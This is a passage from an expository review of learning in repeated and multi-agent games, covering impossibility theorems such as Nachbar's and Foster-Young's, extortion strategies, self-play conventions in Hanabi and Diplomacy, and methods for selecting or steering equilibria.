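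This does not help a player who meets A or B. Suppose the player is patient and thinks the two opponents are equally likely, so defecting first is the better choice. If the opponent is A, the player predicts every later move correctly and both defect forever. A may have initially expected a cooperative partner while allowing some chance of a permanent defector, so both players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. Permanent defection by both is an equilibrium of the repeated game, as the theorem requires, but each player gets 1 when another equilibrium would have given each 3.

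The condition on beliefs is also harder to meet than it sounds. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, discuss a more general version, which roughly requires players not to rule out anything that could happen. This requirement is mild if the game ends after a known number of rounds, but in an endless game it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time. Loftin and Oliehoek also point to a circularity. The opponent's policy depends on what the opponent believes about the player, so a player who wants to include that policy in a belief must already have allowed for what the opponent believes.

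### Nachbar's theorem

No learner can be prepared for every opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short argument for a game in which the opponent can go left or right. For any method of forecasting the opponent's next move from the history, there is a possible opponent who goes right whenever the method gives left a probability above one half, and goes left otherwise. Against this opponent, the method gives the opponent's actual move a probability of at most one half in every round. Nachbar investigates whether players can choose which opponents to be unprepared for without already being coordinated.

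He supposes that the players consider a certain set of policies plausible, and he requires the set to be neutral. Roughly, this means that the set does not depend on the payoffs, treats the two players alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same policy with two actions swapped. It must also include policies that do not randomise. The policies that a finite computer program can carry out form a set of this kind. Ideally, such a set would have two properties:

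- Whenever both players use policies from the set, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- Each player has a best response that belongs to the set.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs can secure both if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the battle of the sexes and matching pennies, the result holds however patient the players are. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ.

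The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies. For any policy that does not randomise, some opposing policy predicts every move and wins every round. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this opponent the policy's "evil twin". A neutral plausible set that contains a policy also contains its evil twin. By the first property, a player who met the twin would learn to predict it and see that continuing to lose was a mistake. The original policy therefore cannot have been a best response to the player's belief, so the second property fails. The same is true of a policy that randomises, because it can be a best response only if the deterministic policies it mixes are best responses too. The 2003 paper extends the theorem to players who randomise and only approximately optimise.

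Nachbar illustrates the problem with players who think the opponent must be showing heads every time, showing tails every time, or tossing a fair coin in every round. An obvious best response is to observe the opponent's first move and then always play whatever beats it. If both players do this, each is following a policy the other thinks impossible. They repeat the same pair of moves from the second round on, and the same player loses every time. The loser sees the winner show a different side of the coin in the second round than in the first, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". Only the coin toss remains, so the loser would attribute even a thousand defeats in a row to chance.

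Enlarging the set does not help, because adding more complicated policies makes a best response more complicated still. A set of every possible policy is sure to contain a best response, but no belief would let a player learn to predict all the policies in it. Nachbar finds the same flaw in fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Each player in effect assumes that the opponent ignores history, though both are responding to it. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies still converge to equilibrium. In some larger games, though, play follows cycles that are obvious to an onlooker but that the players never detect.

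Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that players in many games, including coordination games, can both learn and optimise if they only have to learn the play that results when both optimise. Nachbar requires players to predict any combination of plausible policies, including combinations that no sensible pair would use. In the driving game, the evil twin of "always keep left" keeps right forever, so the two always crash. The crashes harm both drivers equally, so players who optimise don't need to prepare for such a twin. Norman's proof applies to players who know a limit on how many past rounds the other's policy can take into account. In his construction, they randomise until they happen to match and then keep matching, so chance decides between left and right.

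This does not work in matching pennies, where the evil twin gains by thwarting the other player, and Norman shows that the conflict remains there for players who are not too patient. Nachbar's theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in a single round. With A and B, the difficulty is that a first-round mistake is permanent, even if the player forecasts better afterward.

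### Predicting a rational opponent

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove a result that applies to any learning rule, Bayesian or not. They begin with matching pennies played for treats instead of money. The second player buys the first an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, the first player buys the second a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

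Suppose both players forecast each other's intentions accurately. If the first player definitely intends to show heads, the second foresees it and definitely intends tails. But then the first foresees that and prefers tails too. So if both forecasts are accurate, at least one player must be choosing at random, and a perfectly rational player does this only when both options are exactly equally good. Suppose the history so far leads the second player to expect heads with probability 0.127. This player is then indifferent only if

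0.127 × u(buy a cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink a coke) + 0.873 × u(buy a milkshake).

Only finitely many histories can precede a given round, so the player can arrive at only finitely many forecasts, each with its own equation for indifference. If the player's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that they exactly satisfy any of these equations is zero. The economist James Jordan had used this argument for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players by showing that accurate forecasts would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which requires an indifference that again has probability zero.

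The theorem concerns a two-player zero-sum game in which both players use every action with positive probability in every equilibrium. Before play begins, each payoff changes once by a small random amount, and each player sees only his or her own payoffs. For almost all such payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. According to Foster and Young, the forecast probability of some action is badly wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

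This result does not apply to players who know each other's payoffs exactly. When the prize is one dollar, both can work out that the equilibrium is an even mix and predict it correctly. The result may also not apply to players who optimise slightly imperfectly. A player who usually picks the better option, but sometimes picks the other when the difference is small, can randomise without being exactly indifferent. Norman cites work by Yuichi Noguchi in which suitable beliefs lead such players to an approximate equilibrium. Even if neither player ever predicts well, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can match the equilibrium, so an outside observer may see regularities that the players cannot use.

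A player who fails to predict the opponent in matching pennies loses little, because the player can toss a coin and still get close to the value of the game. The same failure could lead to a much larger loss in a game with shared interests. Foster and Young show that if normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs of any finite game, including one with shared interests, prediction fails with positive probability.

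### Partners who forgive every mistake

A and B never forgive a wrong first move, but Loftin and Oliehoek consider a partner who does. A learner, Alice, and her partner, Bob, choose among N actions, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Bob is "open-ended", which means that if Alice commits to one action forever, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action and not on anything she did before, so no mistake can do permanent damage. They prove that for every learning algorithm Alice might use, some open-ended Bob still leaves her with substantial adaptive regret.

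Suppose first that Alice's algorithm always settles on one action eventually. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. With N actions, there must be one that she had at most a 1/N chance of settling on. From then on, Bob plays that action whenever Alice has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice has probably settled on a different action, so she matches Bob only one time in N, though she could have matched him nearly every time by playing the action he chose. Her regret is at least (N − 2)/N, minus an amount that Bob can make as small as he likes. With ten actions, that is about 0.8 out of a possible 1.

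Suppose instead that Alice never stops exploring. Bob calculates how long she is likely to stay with her current action and plays at random for that long, planning to match her only afterwards. She almost always switches before he starts, so she never learns that any action would have earned 1 if she had stuck with it. With ten actions, her regret is about 0.9. An algorithm that decides at random whether to settle or keep exploring does better, but the guaranteed regret with ten actions is still about 0.32.

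Some existing algorithms guarantee low adaptive regret, but they assume that Alice can learn an action's value within a number of rounds that is fixed or grows slowly. Ordinary learners violate this assumption. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has played one action a thousand times, she must play another more than a thousand times before he follows, so each experiment takes longer as the game goes on.

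Bob's behaviour in the proof is very strange, because he uses his complete knowledge of Alice's algorithm to avoid coordinating with her, although he loses exactly as much as she does. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest considering only partners who adapt for a reason. Bob might have to use the simplest policy that is a best response to his beliefs about Alice, or he might reason about her reasoning only a few levels deep. They leave it to future work to find an algorithm with a guarantee under such assumptions. The theorem also has a technical gap. When Alice may or may not settle, the Bob who defeats her may use a policy that no computer could carry out. It is an open question whether some computable algorithm succeeds with every computable open-ended partner.

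### When the stronger player does worse

A single policy is best against one class of opponents, connected finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the other player's reply determines its next state. It is connected if the other player can steer it from any state to any other. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, prove that a player without computational limits has a dominant policy against these machines, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative against every one of them.

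The policy works because the player can undo every experiment. They can try sequences of moves to learn how the machine reacts, then steer it into the cycle with the highest average payoff. If experiments become rarer over time, they don't lower the player's long-run average payoff. A and B are both finite automata, but neither is connected, because once either starts defecting permanently, no sequence of moves by the player can make it stop.

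The machine's designer knows that the stronger player will find its most profitable cycle and stay in it, so the designer can build the machine to make that cycle even better for the machine. The following four-state machine does this in the prisoner's dilemma.

| State | Machine's move | Next state if the player cooperates | Next state if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 3 |
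| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If the stronger player always cooperates, the machine alternates between states 1 and 2, and the player earns 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5. Defecting in state 2 earns 5 once, but the player must then cooperate twice against a defecting machine to return to state 1, so this cycle averages 1.25. Always defecting averages 1. The player's best average is therefore 1.5, which gives the machine an average of 4. A machine with more states could hold the player to barely more than 1 and get nearly 4⅓ itself. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled *The Tyranny of the Weak*, describe this as the weaker player "blackmailing" the stronger one.

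The stronger player loses here because the designer can count on it to respond optimally. If the designer knew that the player would cooperate only with partners who cooperate in every round, the designer would do best to build a machine that always cooperates, and both sides would get 3. A stronger player could therefore avoid the loss by committing to a simple policy, but only if the commitment is credible and comes before the designer chooses a machine.

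In a repeated zero-sum game, the stronger player has the advantage. Gilboa and Samet prove that an unbounded player can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, whether or not the automaton is connected. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain why the prisoner's dilemma is different. In matching pennies, a player who predicts the automaton's next move wins the round whatever that move is, so the automaton cannot reward or punish the player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most a player can get in a round depends on whether the automaton cooperates, so it can do both.

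This also affects how long learning takes. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the other player enters a password, which is a particular sequence of cooperations and defections. A machine with n states can require a password of n − 1 moves, and any learner will miss some password of that length in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. A machine with 31 states can therefore keep defecting for more than a billion rounds. For matching pennies, by contrast, they give a policy that learns to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

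Fortnow and Whang also give the player a grace period to deal with unforgiving machines. They compare a policy only with others that make the same opening moves, so that an early mistake does not count against it. By this standard, one computable policy is best against all finite automata, including A and B. But in the prisoner's dilemma, there is an opponent that runs in polynomial time against which no computable policy comes close to the best possible result, even after a grace period. In matching pennies, however, one computable policy is best against all opponents that run in polynomial time.

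### Commitment and extortion

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each decides whether to swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other's best response is to swerve. The driver who locked the wheel then gets 4, and the one who swerved gets 1. Locking the wheel works only if the other driver can see it and understand what it means. Against a driver known to be short-sighted, it would bring no advantage and might cause a crash.

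Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, and that being rational, well informed or able to communicate can be a handicap. In his example, a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets ten dollars is more likely to get the money if he looks unhinged. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side knows it. Commitment is also risky, because two drivers who lock their wheels at the same moment both get 0.

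A policy can also act as a commitment. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). Under their extortion policies, a player's probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. One of these policies guarantees that the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does.

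| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next | 26 × change in the extortioner's cooperation | (Extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | 7 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the third column is the probability that the extortioner cooperates next, minus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, all multiplied by 26 to clear the fractions. The extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so this column averages zero in the long run. The last column has the same entries, so it also averages zero, which is the three-to-one relation.

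An opponent who adjusts its play only to raise its own score moves towards full cooperation, which is its best response to the extortioner. It then gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. An opponent who recognises the extortion can defect instead and hold both scores to 1. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An opponent who keeps improving its own score therefore does worse than one who could credibly refuse to be exploited.

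Later work found that extortion succeeds less widely than the title suggests. When two extortioners meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, so both surpluses are zero and each player gets 1. In *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* (2013), Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that such policies do not last in an evolving population, partly because they do badly against each other. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reported a tournament among well-known policies in *Extortion and Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). The policy with the highest total was a generous one, related to the extortion policies, that accepts a larger share of the losses when cooperation breaks down.

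In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the policies on people. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this lowered their own payoffs, and their refusal lowered the extortioner's payoff even more.

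## How self-play settles on conventions that strangers do not share

An agent that trains by self-play comes to rely on its partner's responses, much as a driver who locks the steering wheel in a game of chicken relies on the other driver's response. But the agent's training partner is a copy of itself, and a stranger may respond differently. When several sets of responses would work equally well, chance events early in training decide which one the copies learn.

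### How a signal acquires a meaning

In a game with one card and one signal, the first player sees whether the card is A or B, which are equally likely, and shows a red or a blue light. The lights have no meaning at the start. The second player sees only the light and guesses the card. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let s be the probability that the first player shows red for card A, minus the probability of showing red for card B. Let r be the probability that the second player guesses A after red, minus the probability of guessing A after blue. The second player then guesses A more often when the card is A than when it is B, by exactly s × r, and the expected payoff is

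½ + ½ × s × r.

Suppose both players keep adjusting their policies in the direction that raises this payoff. The change in s is proportional to r, and the change in r is proportional to s, so the sum s + r grows exponentially while the difference shrinks. If s starts at 0.03 and r at −0.01, the sum is positive, so both end at 1 and red means A. If they start at −0.03 and 0.01, both end at −1 and red means B. A neural network's random initial weights, or the luck of the first few deals, can produce differences of this size.

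Either way, the players get the maximum payoff of 1. But if the first player comes from a run where red means A and the second from a run where red means B, then s is 1, r is −1, and every guess is wrong. Each convention emerges in half of all runs, so players from different runs average a payoff of ½, the same as if they ignored the light. A larger game may have many such signals, and if ten of them each independently acquire one of two meanings, two runs agree on all ten about once in a thousand times.

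### Hanabi and cross-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack for each colour in ascending order. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. Playing a card that fits on no stack loses the team one of its three lives. The game ends when the lives or the deck run out, and the score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25.

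With so few hints, good players use each one to convey more than its literal content. They agree, for example, that pointing out a card in a certain way means "play this now". Self-play agents develop such codes too, and the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a training method Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster published in 2019, encourages this. Agents sometimes move at random to explore, which makes any code harder to interpret. During training, SAD therefore shows each agent the move its partner would have made without exploring.

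Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, retrained SAD to test whether its codes work between strangers. They trained three agents with each of four network designs. They then paired agents from different training runs, a test they call cross-play, and had each pair play 10,000 games. The twelve agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. Excluding the worst of the twelve raised the cross-play average to only 3.02, so one bad agent does not explain the gap.

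In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner played its second card instead. A game ends after three plays of unsuitable cards. Hu and colleagues trace such failures to the symmetries of Hanabi. Swapping the names of the colours doesn't change the rules, so any code that depends on colour has up to 120 versions that all score the same. The copies in one run settle on one version, but nothing leads another run to the same version. Their training method, Other-Play, exploits this symmetry.

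How badly self-play agents fail with strangers depends a lot on how they trained. Hu and colleagues also trained SAD agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play, safe to discard or unknown. The score with familiar partners hardly changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose to 17.65. The extra task rewards an agent for attending to what a hint literally reveals, which is the same in every run. The researchers also picked one published self-play agent for its cross-play record, and it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

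All these agents score about 24 with their own partners, so that score cannot distinguish an agent that scores 2.5 with strangers from one that scores 21. Cross-play can distinguish them, but it is a lenient test because the "strangers" are trained with the same method and often share the same network design. Hu and colleagues treat it as an easy-to-run first check. An agent that fails is unlikely to coordinate with people, though passing does not guarantee coordination.

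### Diplomacy without negotiation

The Diplomacy board is a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four units and as many centres, and needs 18 centres to win. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit may hold, move to a neighbouring location, cross water with the help of a fleet, or support another unit's move or hold. Units are equally strong, so dislodging a defender usually takes support, which may come from another player's unit. A support order must match the supported unit's order exactly, or it has no effect.

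In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only by guessing each other's orders. If the surviving players agree to a draw, researchers often divide the point for winning by the sum-of-squares rule, under which a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of every player's squared centres. If the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centres, the squares add up to 238. The leader scores 42%, and the player with 5 centres, half as many, scores 10.5%.

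Earlier agents learned Diplomacy from records of human play, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders on a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), the first agent trained without such records.

### How DORA learned

DORA has two neural networks. The value network estimates how well each player will score from a given position, and the proposal network suggests promising orders. On each turn of a training game, the proposal network samples 250 sets of orders for each player, and DORA keeps the 50 most likely. The value network then evaluates the positions that combinations of these orders would lead to, and its estimates form a payoff table for the turn. DORA looks for an equilibrium of this table with 256 rounds of regret matching, a method that favours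 actions with high accumulated regret and that Pluribus also used in poker.

The search produces a probability σ(a) for each combination of orders a. If f(s, a) is the position that follows from position s, the basic rule for updating its value is

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r(s) + γ × sum over a of σ(a) V(f(s, a))].

Here r(s) is any reward at that point, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves. So a position is worth roughly what the players would get if they played this turn's equilibrium and then continued as the network predicts. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders that the search favoured. Better proposals improve the search, whose results train both networks.

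This loop can miss good orders that the proposal network never suggests. In one game against a person, a French army stood deep in Austrian territory, and DORA rated the position as excellent for France. Only two of Austria's more than four million legal combinations of orders would dislodge the army, but the human player quickly found one. To find such moves, DORA takes a strong set of orders, picks a location at random, and changes the orders of the units around it. It tries 1,000 of these variants and adds the best to the table if it beats the current equilibrium by a clear margin. In tests on the two-player version, this raised the agent's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1023. Variants drawn at random from all legal orders raised it only to 956.

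In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact version of the method that considers every legal order provably converges to an equilibrium. All the equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the search finds on a given turn, but with seven players it does. DORA adapts an older method called Nash-Q, and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when a game has several equilibria, small estimation errors may change which one Nash-Q chooses. A choice made in a late position alters the values of the positions before it, so an early accident can spread through the whole policy. Unlike DORA, the 2026 paper avoids this in its analysis by fixing the choice in advance, with ties going to the equilibrium whose worst-off player does best.

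### Beating people without reaching equilibrium

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. Five leading players took part, including the one ranked first on the webDiplomacy site, and they could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73% of the points in 13 games as France, the harder side. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for the luck in DORA's random choice among orders.

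An equilibrium policy would average at least 50% over the two sides against any opponent. To test how close DORA came to equilibrium, the researchers froze it and trained another agent to find a best response. This exploiter started from DORA's networks and could compute the probabilities of DORA's possible orders on every turn, but not which orders DORA would draw. It won 90.5% of games. When DORA searched for additional orders during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%.

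Bakhtin and colleagues do not find this surprising in a game with so many actions. They point out that in Go, some superhuman programs beat others almost every time. Exploiting a fixed opponent is also easier than being hard to exploit, since the exploiter need not balance its own random choices. Even so, DORA played well above the level of the best people but was far from equilibrium. It learned this policy in a two-player zero-sum game, the setting where self-play has the strongest theoretical support.

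### Seven players

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues used a one-versus-six test, in which one agent plays against six copies of another, so an equal share is 1/7, or about 14.3%. They compared DORA with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players directly. SearchBot adds an equilibrium search to a similar network. HumanDNVI-NPU, labelled the human-start agent in the table, began with networks trained on human games and then improved its value estimates by self-play. Throughout its training games, its candidate orders came from the original human-trained network.

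| One copy of | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random seed. The first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

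### Are these different equilibria?

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play from scratch seems to reach an equilibrium very different from the one people play, and that different runs may reach different ones. Differences in strength alone do not explain all of the results, because the stronger of two agents should then score above an equal share, 14.3%, among copies of the weaker. This happened with the human-start agent and SearchBot, where one scored 36.3% among copies of the other and the reverse test gave 0.5%. But DORA and SearchBot each scored below an equal share among copies of the other, and so did DORA and the human-start agent. The same was true of two DORA runs, which are the clearest case because the same method produced both.

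A control experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues suggests that a lone agent does not do badly merely because the other six are identical. They retrained SearchBot on human games with a different network design, and one copy of this version scored 13.9% among six of the original, almost exactly an equal share. Two agents trained separately on human games could therefore play together as equals, unlike two trained separately from scratch. Mismatched conventions explain this difference well. A unit that supports an attack from the wrong direction wastes its turn, and copies of one agent have had millions of turns to learn which direction to expect.

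It is less certain that these conventions are equilibria. If seven copies of an agent are in equilibrium, no replacement for one of them can average more than 1/7 across the seven seats. SearchBot's human-like play follows conventions that other human-trained agents share, but it is not an equilibrium, because the human-start agent scored 36.3% among six copies of SearchBot. DORA passes this test against every agent in the table, but none of them had been trained to beat it. In the two-player game, the best human players couldn't beat DORA, but an agent trained to exploit it won about nine games in ten. Bakhtin and colleagues measured exploitability only in that version.

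Their additional experiments suggest that both convention and skill matter. The human-start agent's score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A variant that also updated its proposals during training games scored 18.6% after 300,000. More self-play usually makes an agent stronger, so the decline suggests that these agents were drifting away from human conventions. The researchers also took an agent trained from scratch without the search for new orders and briefly trained it with the search. Its score among six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%, so at least part of its weakness was a lack of ordinary skill at finding good moves. This suggests that DORA's 11.0% also reflects more than a mismatch of conventions.

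The experiments give good evidence that self-play in Diplomacy produces incompatible conventions, and weaker evidence that those conventions are equilibria. The first finding matters more to someone who has to play with an agent trained this way, because the agent can fail with strangers whether or not its policy is part of an equilibrium.

### When self-play does carry over

MacQueen and Wright argue that self-play succeeds in poker because the game nearly breaks down into two-player contests. Their formula for this starts from what self-play produces. If every copy's regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. In the driving game, one such distribution has both cars on the left half the time and both on the right the other half.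 Each driver gets 1, whereas a driver who committed to the left would crash half the time. But an agent that leaves training keeps only the record of its own actions, which here means choosing each side half the time. Two drivers who do this independently get −4.5 on average.

MacQueen and Wright call the most that a policy can lose when its training partners give way to other players its vulnerability. They prove that, in a game with n players,

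vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

δ measures how far the game is from a set of separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total payoff. It is the largest difference between a player's real payoff and the sum of that player's payoffs in the contests. γ is the most any player could gain in a single contest by switching from the policy they learned in self-play while the opponent keeps theirs.

The proof starts with the set of contests, where each opponent affects a player only through the contest between them, so opponents gain nothing by coordinating. An opponent can gain at most γ by changing policy in that contest, and since the contest's total payoff is fixed, the player loses at most γ. With n − 1 opponents, the loss is at most (n − 1)γ. The real payoffs can differ from this approximation by δ in training and by another δ afterwards, which adds 2δ to the bound. In MacQueen and Wright's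 three-player game of attack and defence, the relaxed player loses β per attacker. There, δ is 0 and γ is β, so the bound is 2β, exactly what that player loses when both others attack.

The conditions need to hold only for policies that self-play reaches. In another example, a dealer gives a bad card to one of three players, who loses if either of the others stays in. The result depends on what both opponents do together, so no set of two-player contests can reproduce it. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and once learners stop doing it, the remaining game can be broken down exactly into two-player contests.

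MacQueen and Wright ran self-play on three-player Leduc poker 900 times from different random starting points, in 30 groups of 30. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound on losses of about 0.026. When they played the policies in each group against one another, the largest loss was between about a third and a half of that bound. No player in these runs could have gained more than 0.013 by switching policies, although earlier researchers had doubted that this kind of self-play finds an equilibrium in three-player Leduc.

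They then repeated the exercise with Tiny Hanabi, which resembles the game with the coloured lights but has two guessers, who must both be right for anyone to score. Of 30 self-play runs, some settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the other. When players from different runs met, the loss was about 1, the whole payoff. The best approximation by two-player contests gave everyone 0.5 whatever happened, with δ at 0.5 and γ near 0. The bound was therefore also 1, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that here. The theorem does not prove that self-play must fail when δ is large, but self-play did fail in this example.

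Pluribus, the six-player poker program, beat professionals both when one copy played against five of them and when five copies played against one. Its game, no-limit Texas hold'em, is too large for MacQueen and Wright to check the two conditions directly, but they conjecture that good players, human or artificial, stay in a part of the game where both conditions nearly hold. Diplomacy does not fit this pattern because two players can gain together, which a fixed-total contest between them cannot represent.

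### Which equilibrium training reaches

The stag hunt, in which a stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters and a hare is worth 3, shows how the starting point selects an equilibrium. If the hunters begin by hunting stag with probabilities p and q, the first hunter's payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p). If each hunter keeps moving in the direction that raises his own payoff, p changes in proportion to 4q − 3 and q in proportion to 4p − 3. They end at stag only if p + q starts above 1.5, which is true for an eighth of the square of possible starting points. From the rest, they learn to hunt hare.

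Training for longer does not help a pair that starts on the wrong side of this line. Garrido-Merchán reaches a similar conclusion about learners that never stop exploring. In an example with equilibria worth 4 and 3, they settle on the one worth 3, because a partner's mistakes reduce its payoff less. More data or a larger network would not change this. The remedies he lists, such as starting with optimistic estimates or forgiving a partner's early errors, all work by biasing how the learner compares its options.

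*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) adds a different bias. Its agents take into account how their own policy affects what the partner learns next. In the stag hunt above, suppose each hunter learns with a step size of 0.05. If the first raises p slightly, the partner's next q rises by an extra 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 times that amount. The first hunter's payoff rises by 4p per unit of q, so the correction is 0.2 × 4p = 0.8p, which always favours stag. If both hunters use it, the dividing line falls from p + q = 1.5 to 1.25, and the share of starting points that lead to stag grows from 12.5% to 28%.

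In Shcherbinin and colleagues' own stag hunt, the correction raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of runs that ended in cooperation rose from 8% to 37%. Agents that anticipated only their own future learning did no better than ordinary ones. The researchers recommend removing the correction once the agents are close to the preferred equilibrium, because it slightly shifts the point where learning stops. The benefit nearly disappeared with neural networks. In a cooperative cooking game, the agents that anticipated their partners' learning had the highest average score, but one run out of 25 accounted for most of that average, and the median was zero for every method.

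Exploration can also select an equilibrium. In Wang and Wu's *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), each player holds a belief about the others' policies, responds to it, and regularly tests it against what the others do. A player whose belief passes the test sometimes tries a new one anyway, but less often the better it is doing. The player doing worst is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. In the long run, play stays near equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff among the players.

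This rule may harm outsiders, even though it sounds fair. When Wang and Wu apply it to firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce, and the firms are patient and observe one another well enough, every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the competitive profit. The firms end up colluding although nobody designed them to. A designer can also make one player explore more readily than the others at the same payoff, which shifts the selection in that player's favour. If every designer did this for its own agent, the designers would again disagree about which equilibrium to choose.

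### Steering learners from outside

A developer who controls the whole training process can aim for a good equilibrium directly. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to maximise their total payoff while limiting how much each agent could gain by swapping one action for another. In a stag hunt, its agents consistently reached the better equilibrium, while standard methods tended towards the safe one. In Harvest, a game in which apples regrow only if the players leave some unpicked, its agents collected a total of 134, against 117 and 94 for two standard methods. But the agents that collected 117 shared their apples more equally.

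Where no one controls the learners, a mediator may be able to steer them with payments, and the total paid can be small if the target is an equilibrium. If a mediator promises slightly more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone, stag becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that something similar is possible even if the mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs at first and sees only how each round ends. The mediator learns the payoffs from the players' reactions, works out which equilibrium it prefers, and guides the players there with recommendations and payments. The average payment per round shrinks to zero, but the guaranteed upper limit on it falls only as roughly the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving that limit takes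 about 256 times as many rounds.

The method assumes that the players keep their regret low in each situation the mediator creates, and it needs a target that can sustain itself. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games, recommendations and shrinking payments cannot bring such players to the mediator's target, and only a permanent subsidy would work. An ordinary participant usually cannot change the others' payoffs, so *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether a player can guide learners to a chosen state through its own moves alone.

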